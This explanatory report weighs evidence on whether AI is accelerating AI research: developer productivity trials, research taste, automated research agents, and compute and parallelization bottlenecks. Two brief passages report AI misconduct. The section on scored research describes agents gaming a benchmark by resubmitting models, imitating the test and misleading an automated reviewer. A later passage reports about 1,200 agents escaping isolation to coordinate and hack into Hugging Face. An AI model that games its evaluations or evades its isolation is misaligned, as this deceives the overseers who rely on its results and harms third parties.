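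METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the real gains were probably larger. Developers had grown so used to AI that some refused to work without it. Others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful.

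METR (2026) explains in a progress report that measuring time per task has also become a problem, because many developers now run several AI agents at once. Someone who works on three tasks in parallel may spend as long on each as before and still finish three times as many. METR is redesigning the experiment and looking at other methods, such as analysing the records coding agents leave behind.

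The trial result and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported are less contradictory than they look, because they come from different people who used different tools several months apart. But both are weak evidence. The trial lost its best cases, and the fourfold gain is self-reported, while METR has found that developers can badly overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Has AI progress become faster?

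According to Anthropic's essay, the length of the tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, down from every seven months before. The faster doubling could mean that AI-written code is speeding up AI research, but the timing doesn't fit very well.

In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about 4 minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours. The task length doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code during the first year and most of it later, so these figures don't show progress speeding up as AI took over code writing. However, three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and progress in the second year might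 have been slower without AI's help.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is the company's judgement of its own work, and it does not rule out smaller gains or short bursts above a factor of two. It fits the rest of the evidence, in which gains in output shrink at every step from lines of code to finished work.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9%, less than the 15% needed for AI progress to feed on itself. This comparison rests on a chain of rough estimates.

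They get the 15% from a condition with three factors:

returns to research effort × rise in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The third factor is the best measured. Across many models, the index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7 times (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. If the returns to research are 1, the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

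The value of 1 is the weak part, since it holds only if algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow equally fast. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, so the growth of total effort is partly a guess. That growth may have sped up recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. If effort were growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the required gain would be about 19% per point.

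The 9% comes from the survey of Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. If their productivity then rose 4 times over 16 points, it rose about 9% per point. The same calculation with other figures for the total gain gives:

| Assumed rise in productivity over 16 points | Rise per point |
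|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 2% |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 4% |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% |
| 8 times (Anthropic's lines of code) | 14% |

Even if every extra line of code were worth as much as an old one, the result would fall just short of 15%. To reach 15%, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff likely overestimated their gains, and a researcher who works 4 times as fast doesn't produce 4 times the research if experiments take as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If human work also made up a third of research effort, and the rest grew no faster than usual, quadrupling the human work would multiply the total by about 1.6, or 3% per point. The calculation also combines figures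 for two models, because staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

But an average over 16 points can understate the most recent gains. Early chatbots hardly helped researchers, so a point gained recently is probably worth more than one gained in 2025. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each would have been worth 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

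A direct test would compare researchers' productivity with two successive models. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. They call for a randomised trial of this kind, which would measure what researchers achieve with models of different ability.

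## Do planning and research judgment hold progress back?

AI companies now write code and run experiments much faster than they did two years ago, but their research as a whole has sped up much less. One common explanation is that people still decide what the code is for. If so, planning and judgment would hold research back no matter how fast the other work became.

"Planning and judgment" covers several abilities, which may improve at different rates. Take a researcher who wants a chatbot to make up fewer facts:

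- *Carrying a long task through* means getting an experiment to work over several days, fixing whatever breaks and remembering what it was for.
- *Planning under uncertainty* means deciding which experiment to run first, how much of the budget to hold back and when to give up on an approach.
- *Judgment* means seeing which ideas are promising, and whether invented facts are the right problem to work on at all.

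Researchers often call judgment about problems and ideas "research taste".

### Why judgment becomes scarcer

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 10 spent deciding what to do and 90 spent doing it. If AI makes the second part ten times faster, the project takes 19 hours, and more than half of that time is spent deciding. Anthropic describes something similar among its own staff, who can now run an experiment in almost no time and come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

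Counting hours probably understates the importance of judgment. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said that planning mattered a great deal but took little dedicated time. If planning took only 2% of their time, then by Amdahl's law research could go up to 50 times faster with people still doing all the planning. But a badly chosen project can waste months of everybody's work, and that loss doesn't appear in the hours spent choosing it.

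*Does AI speed up research?*, a blog post by Iyer and another research assistant, goes through the stages of a research project and finds that AI helps least with taste. One reason is that taste is hard to train, because nobody can rerun the history of science to see which neglected ideas would have succeeded. The post relies largely on the writers' own experience, which is better evidence about research assistants' work than about the work of the people they assist.

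The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made a related argument about firms in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They treat AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which makes judgment more valuable because somebody has to decide how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose a bank's software gives a payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent. A fraud would cost $500, so letting the payment through costs $25 on average. If blocking an honest customer does $20 of damage, blocking costs $19 on average and the bank should block the payment. If the damage is $40, blocking costs $38 on average and the bank should let the payment through. Somebody at the bank has to judge how large that damage is, because better fraud predictions can't supply the figure.

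But a bank that has made thousands of such decisions could train AI to imitate them. Judgment is likely to stay scarce for longer where decisions are rare and their results take years to appear.

### Judgment as a substitute for computing power

Better judgment has much the same effect as more compute for experiments. If one in ten of a team's ideas succeeds, 100 experiments produce 10 successes. If the team gets better at choosing ideas, so that one in five succeeds, it gets 20 successes from the same compute. With its old judgment, it would have needed 200 experiments to get that many.

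An AI's research judgment doesn't have to be very good to be useful. Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would work, and an AI that approves 60% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. It approves 60 good ideas and 180 bad ones, so a quarter of the approved ideas work. Although the AI rejects 40 good ideas, the team gets two and a half times as many successes per experiment as it would by testing ideas at random. This requires a large supply of ideas, which AI can easily provide.

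A team with poor judgment can also make up for it by running more experiments. Anthropic uses this argument to suggest that AI progress may not need much judgment. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make existing systems bigger and fix what breaks. On this view, AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never learned to choose research directions.

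The AI Futures model, which replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, multiplies the number of experiments a company can run by how much the average experiment contributes to progress. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine the number of experiments, and research taste determines the average contribution. Doubling the number of experiments therefore makes up for halving research taste.

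But experiments need chips as well as code. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (illustrative numbers, not the model's), coding ten times as fast allows 1.8 times as many experiments, and instant coding allows only twice as many. To speed up research further, the company needs more chips or better taste. Taste therefore becomes more valuable as coding gets faster, at least while chips are scarce.

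The model's estimate of how fast AI's research taste will improve is a guess based on how fast AI has improved on other measures. A reader of the model suggested that people's taste might also improve faster, because researchers who run more experiments get more feedback. That seems plausible, though a researcher who leaves all the experiments to AI may learn less from each one.

Extra experiments also become less useful if they keep finding the same kind of improvement. Iyer describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that easily picks the apples on low branches but can't reach the high ones. Cunningham and Shetty thought that by March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running the agent again would not produce a second week's worth, because it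 would already have found the improvements within its reach.

Iyer concludes that AI lacks the taste for groundbreaking ideas. In the apple model, some improvements are out of the agents' reach, but the model doesn't specify why. The agents might choose badly or lose track of long projects, or the experiments might be too expensive.

### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited evidence on how well AI handles long tasks. An AI with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, though it may finish them in much less time. According to Anthropic, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

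A long time horizon requires some planning, because completing a two-day programming task involves putting the steps in a sensible order and recovering from mistakes. But the people who write the test choose the goal and decide what counts as success, so the AI never has to judge whether the task is worth doing.

The tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out that tests rarely include "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of background or involve other people. Such tasks are hard to score. They think that highly automated AI research would probably require AI to handle messy tasks and to complete tasks that take people several months.

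An AI's success on tasks that take days may not predict its success on projects that take months. Suppose an AI completes 70% of day-long tasks, and a project consists of ten such tasks, all of which must go right. If the AI never noticed its failures, it would complete only 3% of these projects successfully. If it noticed every failure and could try again, it would complete them all, with an average of about 14 task attempts per project. The AI has the same time horizon in both cases, but only in the second can it tell when something has gone wrong, which in research is often a matter of judgment.

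### Can AI tell which ideas will work?

Anthropic tested judgment more directly with real research sessions from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful detour. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to each of these points and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better.

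Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so these figures don't show that Claude had better judgment than the company's researchers. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

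The two sets together suggest that Claude did not yet match the researchers. If it wins 64% of the time when people choose badly and 20% when they choose well, it would win half of all decisions only if people chose badly about two thirds of the time, and Anthropic's researchers are presumably better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is still evidence of improvement, although a Claude model did the judging. The test also covers small decisions, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing, so it would not detect poor judgment about which project to start.

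Choosing between whole ideas may be harder. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But in a small informal test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were each given the core ideas of 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by trial and error, and compared the papers two at a time. None was much good at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, and longer summaries of the methods didn't help much.

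Citations, however, are a poor measure of how good an idea is, since a paper may attract them because of its authors' fame or its timing. No human experts took the test, so it is also unclear how much anyone could have predicted from a summary. The result is a reason to doubt that these models had superhuman taste, but it doesn't show that their taste was worse than a typical researcher's.

### Research with a score to improve

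Judgment matters less when an agent can try many ideas and quickly see which one scores best. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

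In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) repeated the approach on ten known kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattering users, deceiving them or obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores and then tried again.

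Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing any scores or getting a second try. The agents' result was the best of about 150 methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat.

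In a comparison more relevant to judgment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. This suggests that an experienced person's choice of where to start adds little when the agents can test dozens of methods. It doesn't show that the agents could manage without human ideas, because they had all read the same published research.

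The agents were not especially original either. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% involved training the model on its own non-flattering answers. Runs with more varied ideas did no better than the rest. With quick and reliable scores, the agents seem to have relied mostly on persistence where they would otherwise have needed research taste.

All of this depends on a score that is hard to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Some agents created training data that imitated the test, or misled the automated reviewer about what they were doing. Deciding whether a high score reflects a real improvement also takes judgment, and here people had built much of that judgment into the test beforehand.

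### Research without a score

Most scientific questions don't come with a score for judging answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to describe and control the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for AI use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

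The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents didn't start badly. The original authors found their hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble began when those ideas met difficulties:

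- The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5.
- The agent working on data detection tried a handful of approaches, rejected them on weak evidence and argued that no such detector could exist. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".
- Both agents used less than half of their AI budget.
- A separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed direction.

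These look like failures of planning, such as running out of time, as much as failures of judgment, such as picking a dull question. An agent might have either problem without the other. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got stuck on an early conclusion.

The AI reviewer found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, its reviews could help train better researchers. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and the experiment can't show whether this one would also recognise good research.

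Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, running in OpenAI's coding tool. The model made a different planning mistake, spending the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a more realistic dataset, but again made no new contribution.

The test covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The original researchers had spent months on the work, compared with six days for the agents. Some organisers are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they disclose this. The organisers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its use for AI research. Still, the agents left time and money unused, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the failures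 very well.

Both this experiment and Chen's used Claude Opus 4.8. The model beat experienced researchers when it could score an idea every half hour, but produced clearly inadequate papers when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The experiments differ in other ways too, but whether the model had a score to improve seems likely to matter most. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development at leading companies is answering open-ended questions and how much is improving a known score. If it is mostly improving a known score, weak judgment may slow AI progress much less than it would slow science in general.

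### What AI companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is mostly about carrying out tasks, since people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

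Even for that, the agents often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose 70% of such tasks succeeded and people intervened in 55% of the successes. The agents would then have completed about 32% of all such tasks without help. Some interventions were probably minor, and researchers may also interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds.

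OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. High-level planning made up a minimal share, although OpenAI's researchers had begun to delegate longer and more complex tasks. That share may understate how much the agents decide, because deciding to drop a project can take one sentence while writing its code can take thousands of lines. But OpenAI's description suggests that people make the important decisions.

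Anthropic reports faster progress on tasks without a clear specification. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days. The task required planning under uncertainty but little judgment about goals, because everyone agreed that the jobs should stop crashing.

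In August, Claude completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. People could still choose every research direction even if this figure reached 100%, since high-level supervision usually involves choosing directions. But the figure does show that people have stopped managing many of the steps, which is a large change.

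### Planning outside research

There is less evidence about AI's planning in other work. Kirgis and colleagues had previously used a similar setup, with the older Claude Opus 4.6, to build and release an iPhone app without human help. That takes many steps, but developers know roughly what a finished app looks like.

They also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game. The models could keep notes on what they had learned, but they played no better after 30 games, whereas a person usually improves with that much practice. Board games are a narrow test of strategy, but the same failure would matter in a business, where a manager who can't learn from mistakes will probably repeat them.

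Firms also get fewer chances to replace judgment with trial and error. An online shop can test 50 versions of a page in a week, but a car maker can't build 50 factories to see which does best, and if it builds the wrong one, it finds out years later. Automating execution therefore helps most with decisions that a firm can reverse quickly. AI would need judgment as good as an experienced manager's before a firm could sensibly trust it with large decisions whose results come slowly.

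### Why experts still disagree

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automating AI research, with participants from AI companies, universities, government and civil society. They broadly agreed that AI would do more and more of the research, but disagreed about whether progress would then speed up or level off. Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past one another because they assumed different models of research.

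| Model of automation | What happens to planning and judgment | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, "explosion" | AI takes them over soon after the easier tasks | Speeds up more and more |
| Productivity multiplier, "fizzle" | AI takes over more of them, but the extra research achieves too little | Levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | People keep them, and they limit the pace | Continues at a manageable speed |
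| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | May be very fast, with people still central |

These models are hard to tell apart in advance because each can explain evidence that seems to contradict it. At the time, AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Somebody who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while somebody who expected fast progress could blame poor software that would soon improve. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks may mean that the remaining tasks will follow, or that AI has automated most of the easy ones and progress is about to stall.

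The evidence from 2026 has the same problem. The two rejected papers fit the Amdahl's law model, since AI did the engineering but not the research. They also fit the explosion model, in which judgment is one of the last abilities AI gains. Anthropic favours something close to the second interpretation. It notes that AI once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and then became good at both, and suspects research taste will be similar. But jokes and riddles are easier to collect in large numbers than examples of good research decisions with known results.

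Better measurements would help answer this question. Toner and colleagues sort AI research tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of several tests for engineering, a few for running experiments and none for proposing ideas or setting strategy. They warn that there may be little sign of progress on the top levels until shortly before AI can do everything.

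They also suggest looking at how AI companies spend their own money. A company that trusted AI's research judgment would let it design a growing share of the experiments that use scarce chips. A company that expected to automate only the engineering might lay off junior engineers while hiring more research scientists. Neither sign would be conclusive, and hiring would probably change late. But a company that gives AI control of expensive experiments has a strong reason to find out whether the AI chooses them well.

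## Can computing power, experiments and physical work limit the gains from automated thinking?

If AI could do every cognitive task, including choosing which problems to work on, thinking would cost almost nothing. The pace of growth would then depend on how quickly computing power, experiments and physical work could expand. AI's ideas would still need testing, on chips in AI research and on cells, animals and patients in medicine. People or robots would also have to lay the cables and build the factories.

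### Experiments need chips

AI companies use chips to train their main models, run AI workers and test research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues treat each use as a possible separate bottleneck. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run that researcher's experiment at the same time. Some analyses leave this problem out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out when AI thinking can replace human thinking but leaves experimental compute to later research.

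In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt to measure how far thinking can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. They estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and researchers' labour. If σ is above 1, plentiful thinking can compensate for scarce chips, for example through more careful experiment design. If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

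Their model gives the conditions for AI progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips once AI does all the research:

| σ between compute and labour | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | the returns to research effort (r) are above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1 divided by labour's weight in research (above 2 if labour and compute have equal weight) |
| Below 1 | each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would cause an explosion |

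Whitfill and Wu find the last condition "fairly implausible", so a great deal depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

The estimate of σ uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and a higher σ means that companies shifted more strongly towards compute in response. The estimated σ is 2.58, which means that each halving of compute's relative price led companies to use about six times as much compute per employee.

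But the companies' models also grew much larger, and testing an idea for a large model may require a large experiment. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments the research compute could run at the size of the company's main training run. This version estimates σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

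How can the same companies produce such different answers? Over the years they spent a growing share of their money on compute, and this can mean two things. In the following invented example, wages stay the same while the main model becomes 100 times as large:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on staff | $10 million | $30 million |
| Spending on research compute | $10 million | $90 million |
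| Price of one unit of compute | $1 million | $0.25 million |
| Units of compute bought | 10 | 360 |
| Price of a full-sized experiment | $1 million | $25 million |
| Full-sized experiments bought | 10 | 3.6 |

As compute became cheaper, the company spent a larger share of its budget on it, as buyers do with a good substitute. This implies a σ of about 1.8. But the company also spent a larger share on full-sized experiments as they became more expensive, which suggests that it couldn't easily replace them and implies a σ of about 0.7.

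The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption has little effect on the version with raw compute if the true ratio was fairly stable. In the version with full-sized experiments, it keeps the number of possible experiments constant, so the estimate near zero reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices, not how companies changed their experiments. The staff numbers also include people who did no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

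Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with fewer years, with DeepMind alone and with other ways of measuring prices. They always found that full-sized experiments and labour were complements. They found that raw compute and labour were substitutes except when they adjusted the price of compute, which gave a σ of 0.89. That value would limit research effort, but if staff and compute began with equal shares of spending, unlimited thinking could still multiply it by roughly 300. At a σ of 0.5, unlimited thinking could only double it.

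Better data would help, but the answer depends mostly on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, the chips for one full-sized experiment can run a thousand tests. A fixed advantage like this raises the limit on research effort, but removing the limit would require AI researchers to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient algorithms alone don't remove the limit, because they make the main training run and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion.

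Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether small experiments can predict results at large scale. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. But the Transformer design brings large gains in big training runs and only fairly small gains in small runs, so a team that tested it only at small scale might have dismissed it. An AI company could check its own records to see how many of the improvements that worked at full size had looked promising in small tests. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials, which would be more convincing than any further analysis of company budgets.

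### Work that has to happen in order

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If each training run took that long and had to finish before the next began, a company could produce at most four generations of models a year, however clever its AI researchers were.

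A company can get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from the start, or by using better algorithms to shorten the run. If a model of a given ability came to need only a quarter of the training, a three-month run would take about three weeks. But the company would have to choose the shorter run over using the saving to train a stronger model. Nobody has direct evidence on how much time these methods can save.

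Long training runs are one example of a more general limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models wrongly allow research to go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. He gives the example of a robot factory, which won't be twice as productive in ten minutes however many engineers join the team today, because the engineers have to find improvements, install them, test them and then try again.

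Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, adds something he calls parallelization technology to the usual model. This is whatever lets people or AI systems divide up research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

effective effort = min(researchers available, researchers that current tools can keep usefully busy)

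Suppose an AI company can run a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 of them usefully busy. Doubling the number of researchers would add nothing, but better software for coordinating them might raise the limit to 20,000, which would double the company's effective effort.

What happens after full automation depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard prediction holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers but faster than technology in general, research progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

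Trammell expects two difficulties in AI research. Experiments have "serial depth", meaning that each calculation may depend on the one before, and only faster chips or similar advances can speed up the sequence. AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. They have some advantages over people, since they can share code and notes immediately and a new copy needs no training, but copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

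AI agents can coordinate in large numbers. In July 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation set up a message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But attacking a computer system is very different from carrying out a research programme, so we can infer little from the incident about how much useful research 1,200 agents could do together.

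Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He claims only that we can't tell from historical growth rates whether limits on parallel work will delay it, because in the past a lack of researchers was usually a tighter limit than the difficulty of coordinating them. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat what others have done.

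### Why software would gain more than medicine

Chips and training runs limit AI research, but other sciences need other equipment, and some need much more of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones built a model to compare fields. (He is not the Charles Jones who wrote about weak links in the whole economy.) In the model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the fast ones.

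Benjamin Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter θ. At his preferred value, θ = −1, progress depends on the harmonic average of the tasks' productivity, which is equivalent to a σ of 0.5 between tasks. Jones (2026) gave an example in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. If every task starts with a productivity of 1 and half of them become infinitely productive, the harmonic average rises only to 2.

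A laboratory can do better than this by moving its money. If AI makes half of the tasks free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half. For a fixed budget and θ = −1, the model then reduces to

speed-up = 1 / (s/√k + 1 − s)²

where s is the share of the budget that went to the tasks AI now does, and k is how many times more AI achieves at those tasks for the same money. With s at one half and k infinite, research goes four times as fast.

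Software design is mostly thinking. Suppose that AI can do tasks that make up 95% of the budget, such as design, coding and testing, while people still have to find out what users want. In drug development, suppose AI can do only 40%, such as reading the literature, proposing molecules and analysing results. The rest pays for experiments on cells and animals and for trials in patients. These shares are invented, but they show how differently the two fields respond:

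| AI achieves, for the same money | Software development | Drug development |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 8.1 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |
| 100 times as much | 48 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast |
| Infinitely more | 400 times as fast | 2.8 times as fast |

In drug development, an AI 100 times as productive as people would help almost as much as an infinitely productive one. Beyond that point, increasing the share of tasks that AI can do would help much more than making it more productive. Benjamin Jones reaches the same conclusion for research in general. He considers a field that spends a third of its budget on equipment and where people do half of the tasks. To speed up the field tenfold, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, no matter how intelligent it was. An infinitely productive AI that took over 90% of them could speed up the field 225 times,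 but only if the existing equipment also became infinitely productive, which might happen with computers but won't with centrifuges and particle accelerators.

AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one important step in biology vastly faster. But a team developing a cancer drug also has to establish what a protein does in the disease, find a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Benjamin Jones doesn't expect AlphaFold to make the discovery of cancer drugs anywhere near ten times faster.

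AI research happens mostly on computers, as software development does, but companies also spend heavily on experiments. If researchers' pay makes up a third of the cost, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, infinitely productive thinking at θ = −1 would make research 2.25 times as fast if the company spent what it saved on more chips. With no extra chips, research would be only 1.5 times as fast. Software alone could then not drive an intelligence explosion unless thinking can replace compute much more easily than θ = −1 implies.

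The evidence for θ = −1 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found a negative θ in every field, with a median of about −1. But they compared teams with different members and didn't observe what happens when a machine takes over a task. How a team performs with one weak scientist may be a poor predictor of how a laboratory performs with an extremely capable AI.

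The model may also overstate how much experiments limit the gains from AI. If AI's better judgment doubled the share of drug candidates that succeed in trials, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. In the formula, this would be a rise in the productivity of trials, which the drug example treats as fixed.

But a budget doesn't show how long research takes. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists approvals for biology research on people and animals, legal agreements between universities, and permission to use protected genetic data, each of which can take many months. Training a scientist takes years. A government could shorten the approvals, and AI scientists would not need the training, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years.

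These speed-ups describe the start of the process, and they shrink as the field advances if ideas get harder to find. Growth in the whole economy also depends on a second averaging step, across industries, which Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Suppose two equally important industries combine with the same θ of −1. If productivity rises tenfold in one and doesn't change in the other, the average rises only 1.8 times. Faster progress in software would therefore add little to overall growth if productivity in construction and health care didn't improve.

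### Work that growth can do without

Growth may not require every kind of work to expand. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides all work into bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which is not.

In his model, people or computers can do any task, and each task requires a certain amount of compute to reproduce an hour of human work. A task is bottleneck work if the economy can't keep growing without either doing ever more of it or making each extra hour of it ever more valuable. Generating electricity is a plausible example, because factories and data centres can't expand without power. Singing in a village choir probably isn't bottleneck work, because the economy could become a thousand times larger without an extra hour of singing becoming a thousand times more valuable.

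The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work because an hour of it becomes more and more valuable, until it is worth more than the compute needed to reproduce it. An hour of supplementary work may never become that valuable, so people may keep doing it even though AI could. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks this could be true of much of the work people do now. He expects compute to go to problems such as reducing threats to humanity's survival.

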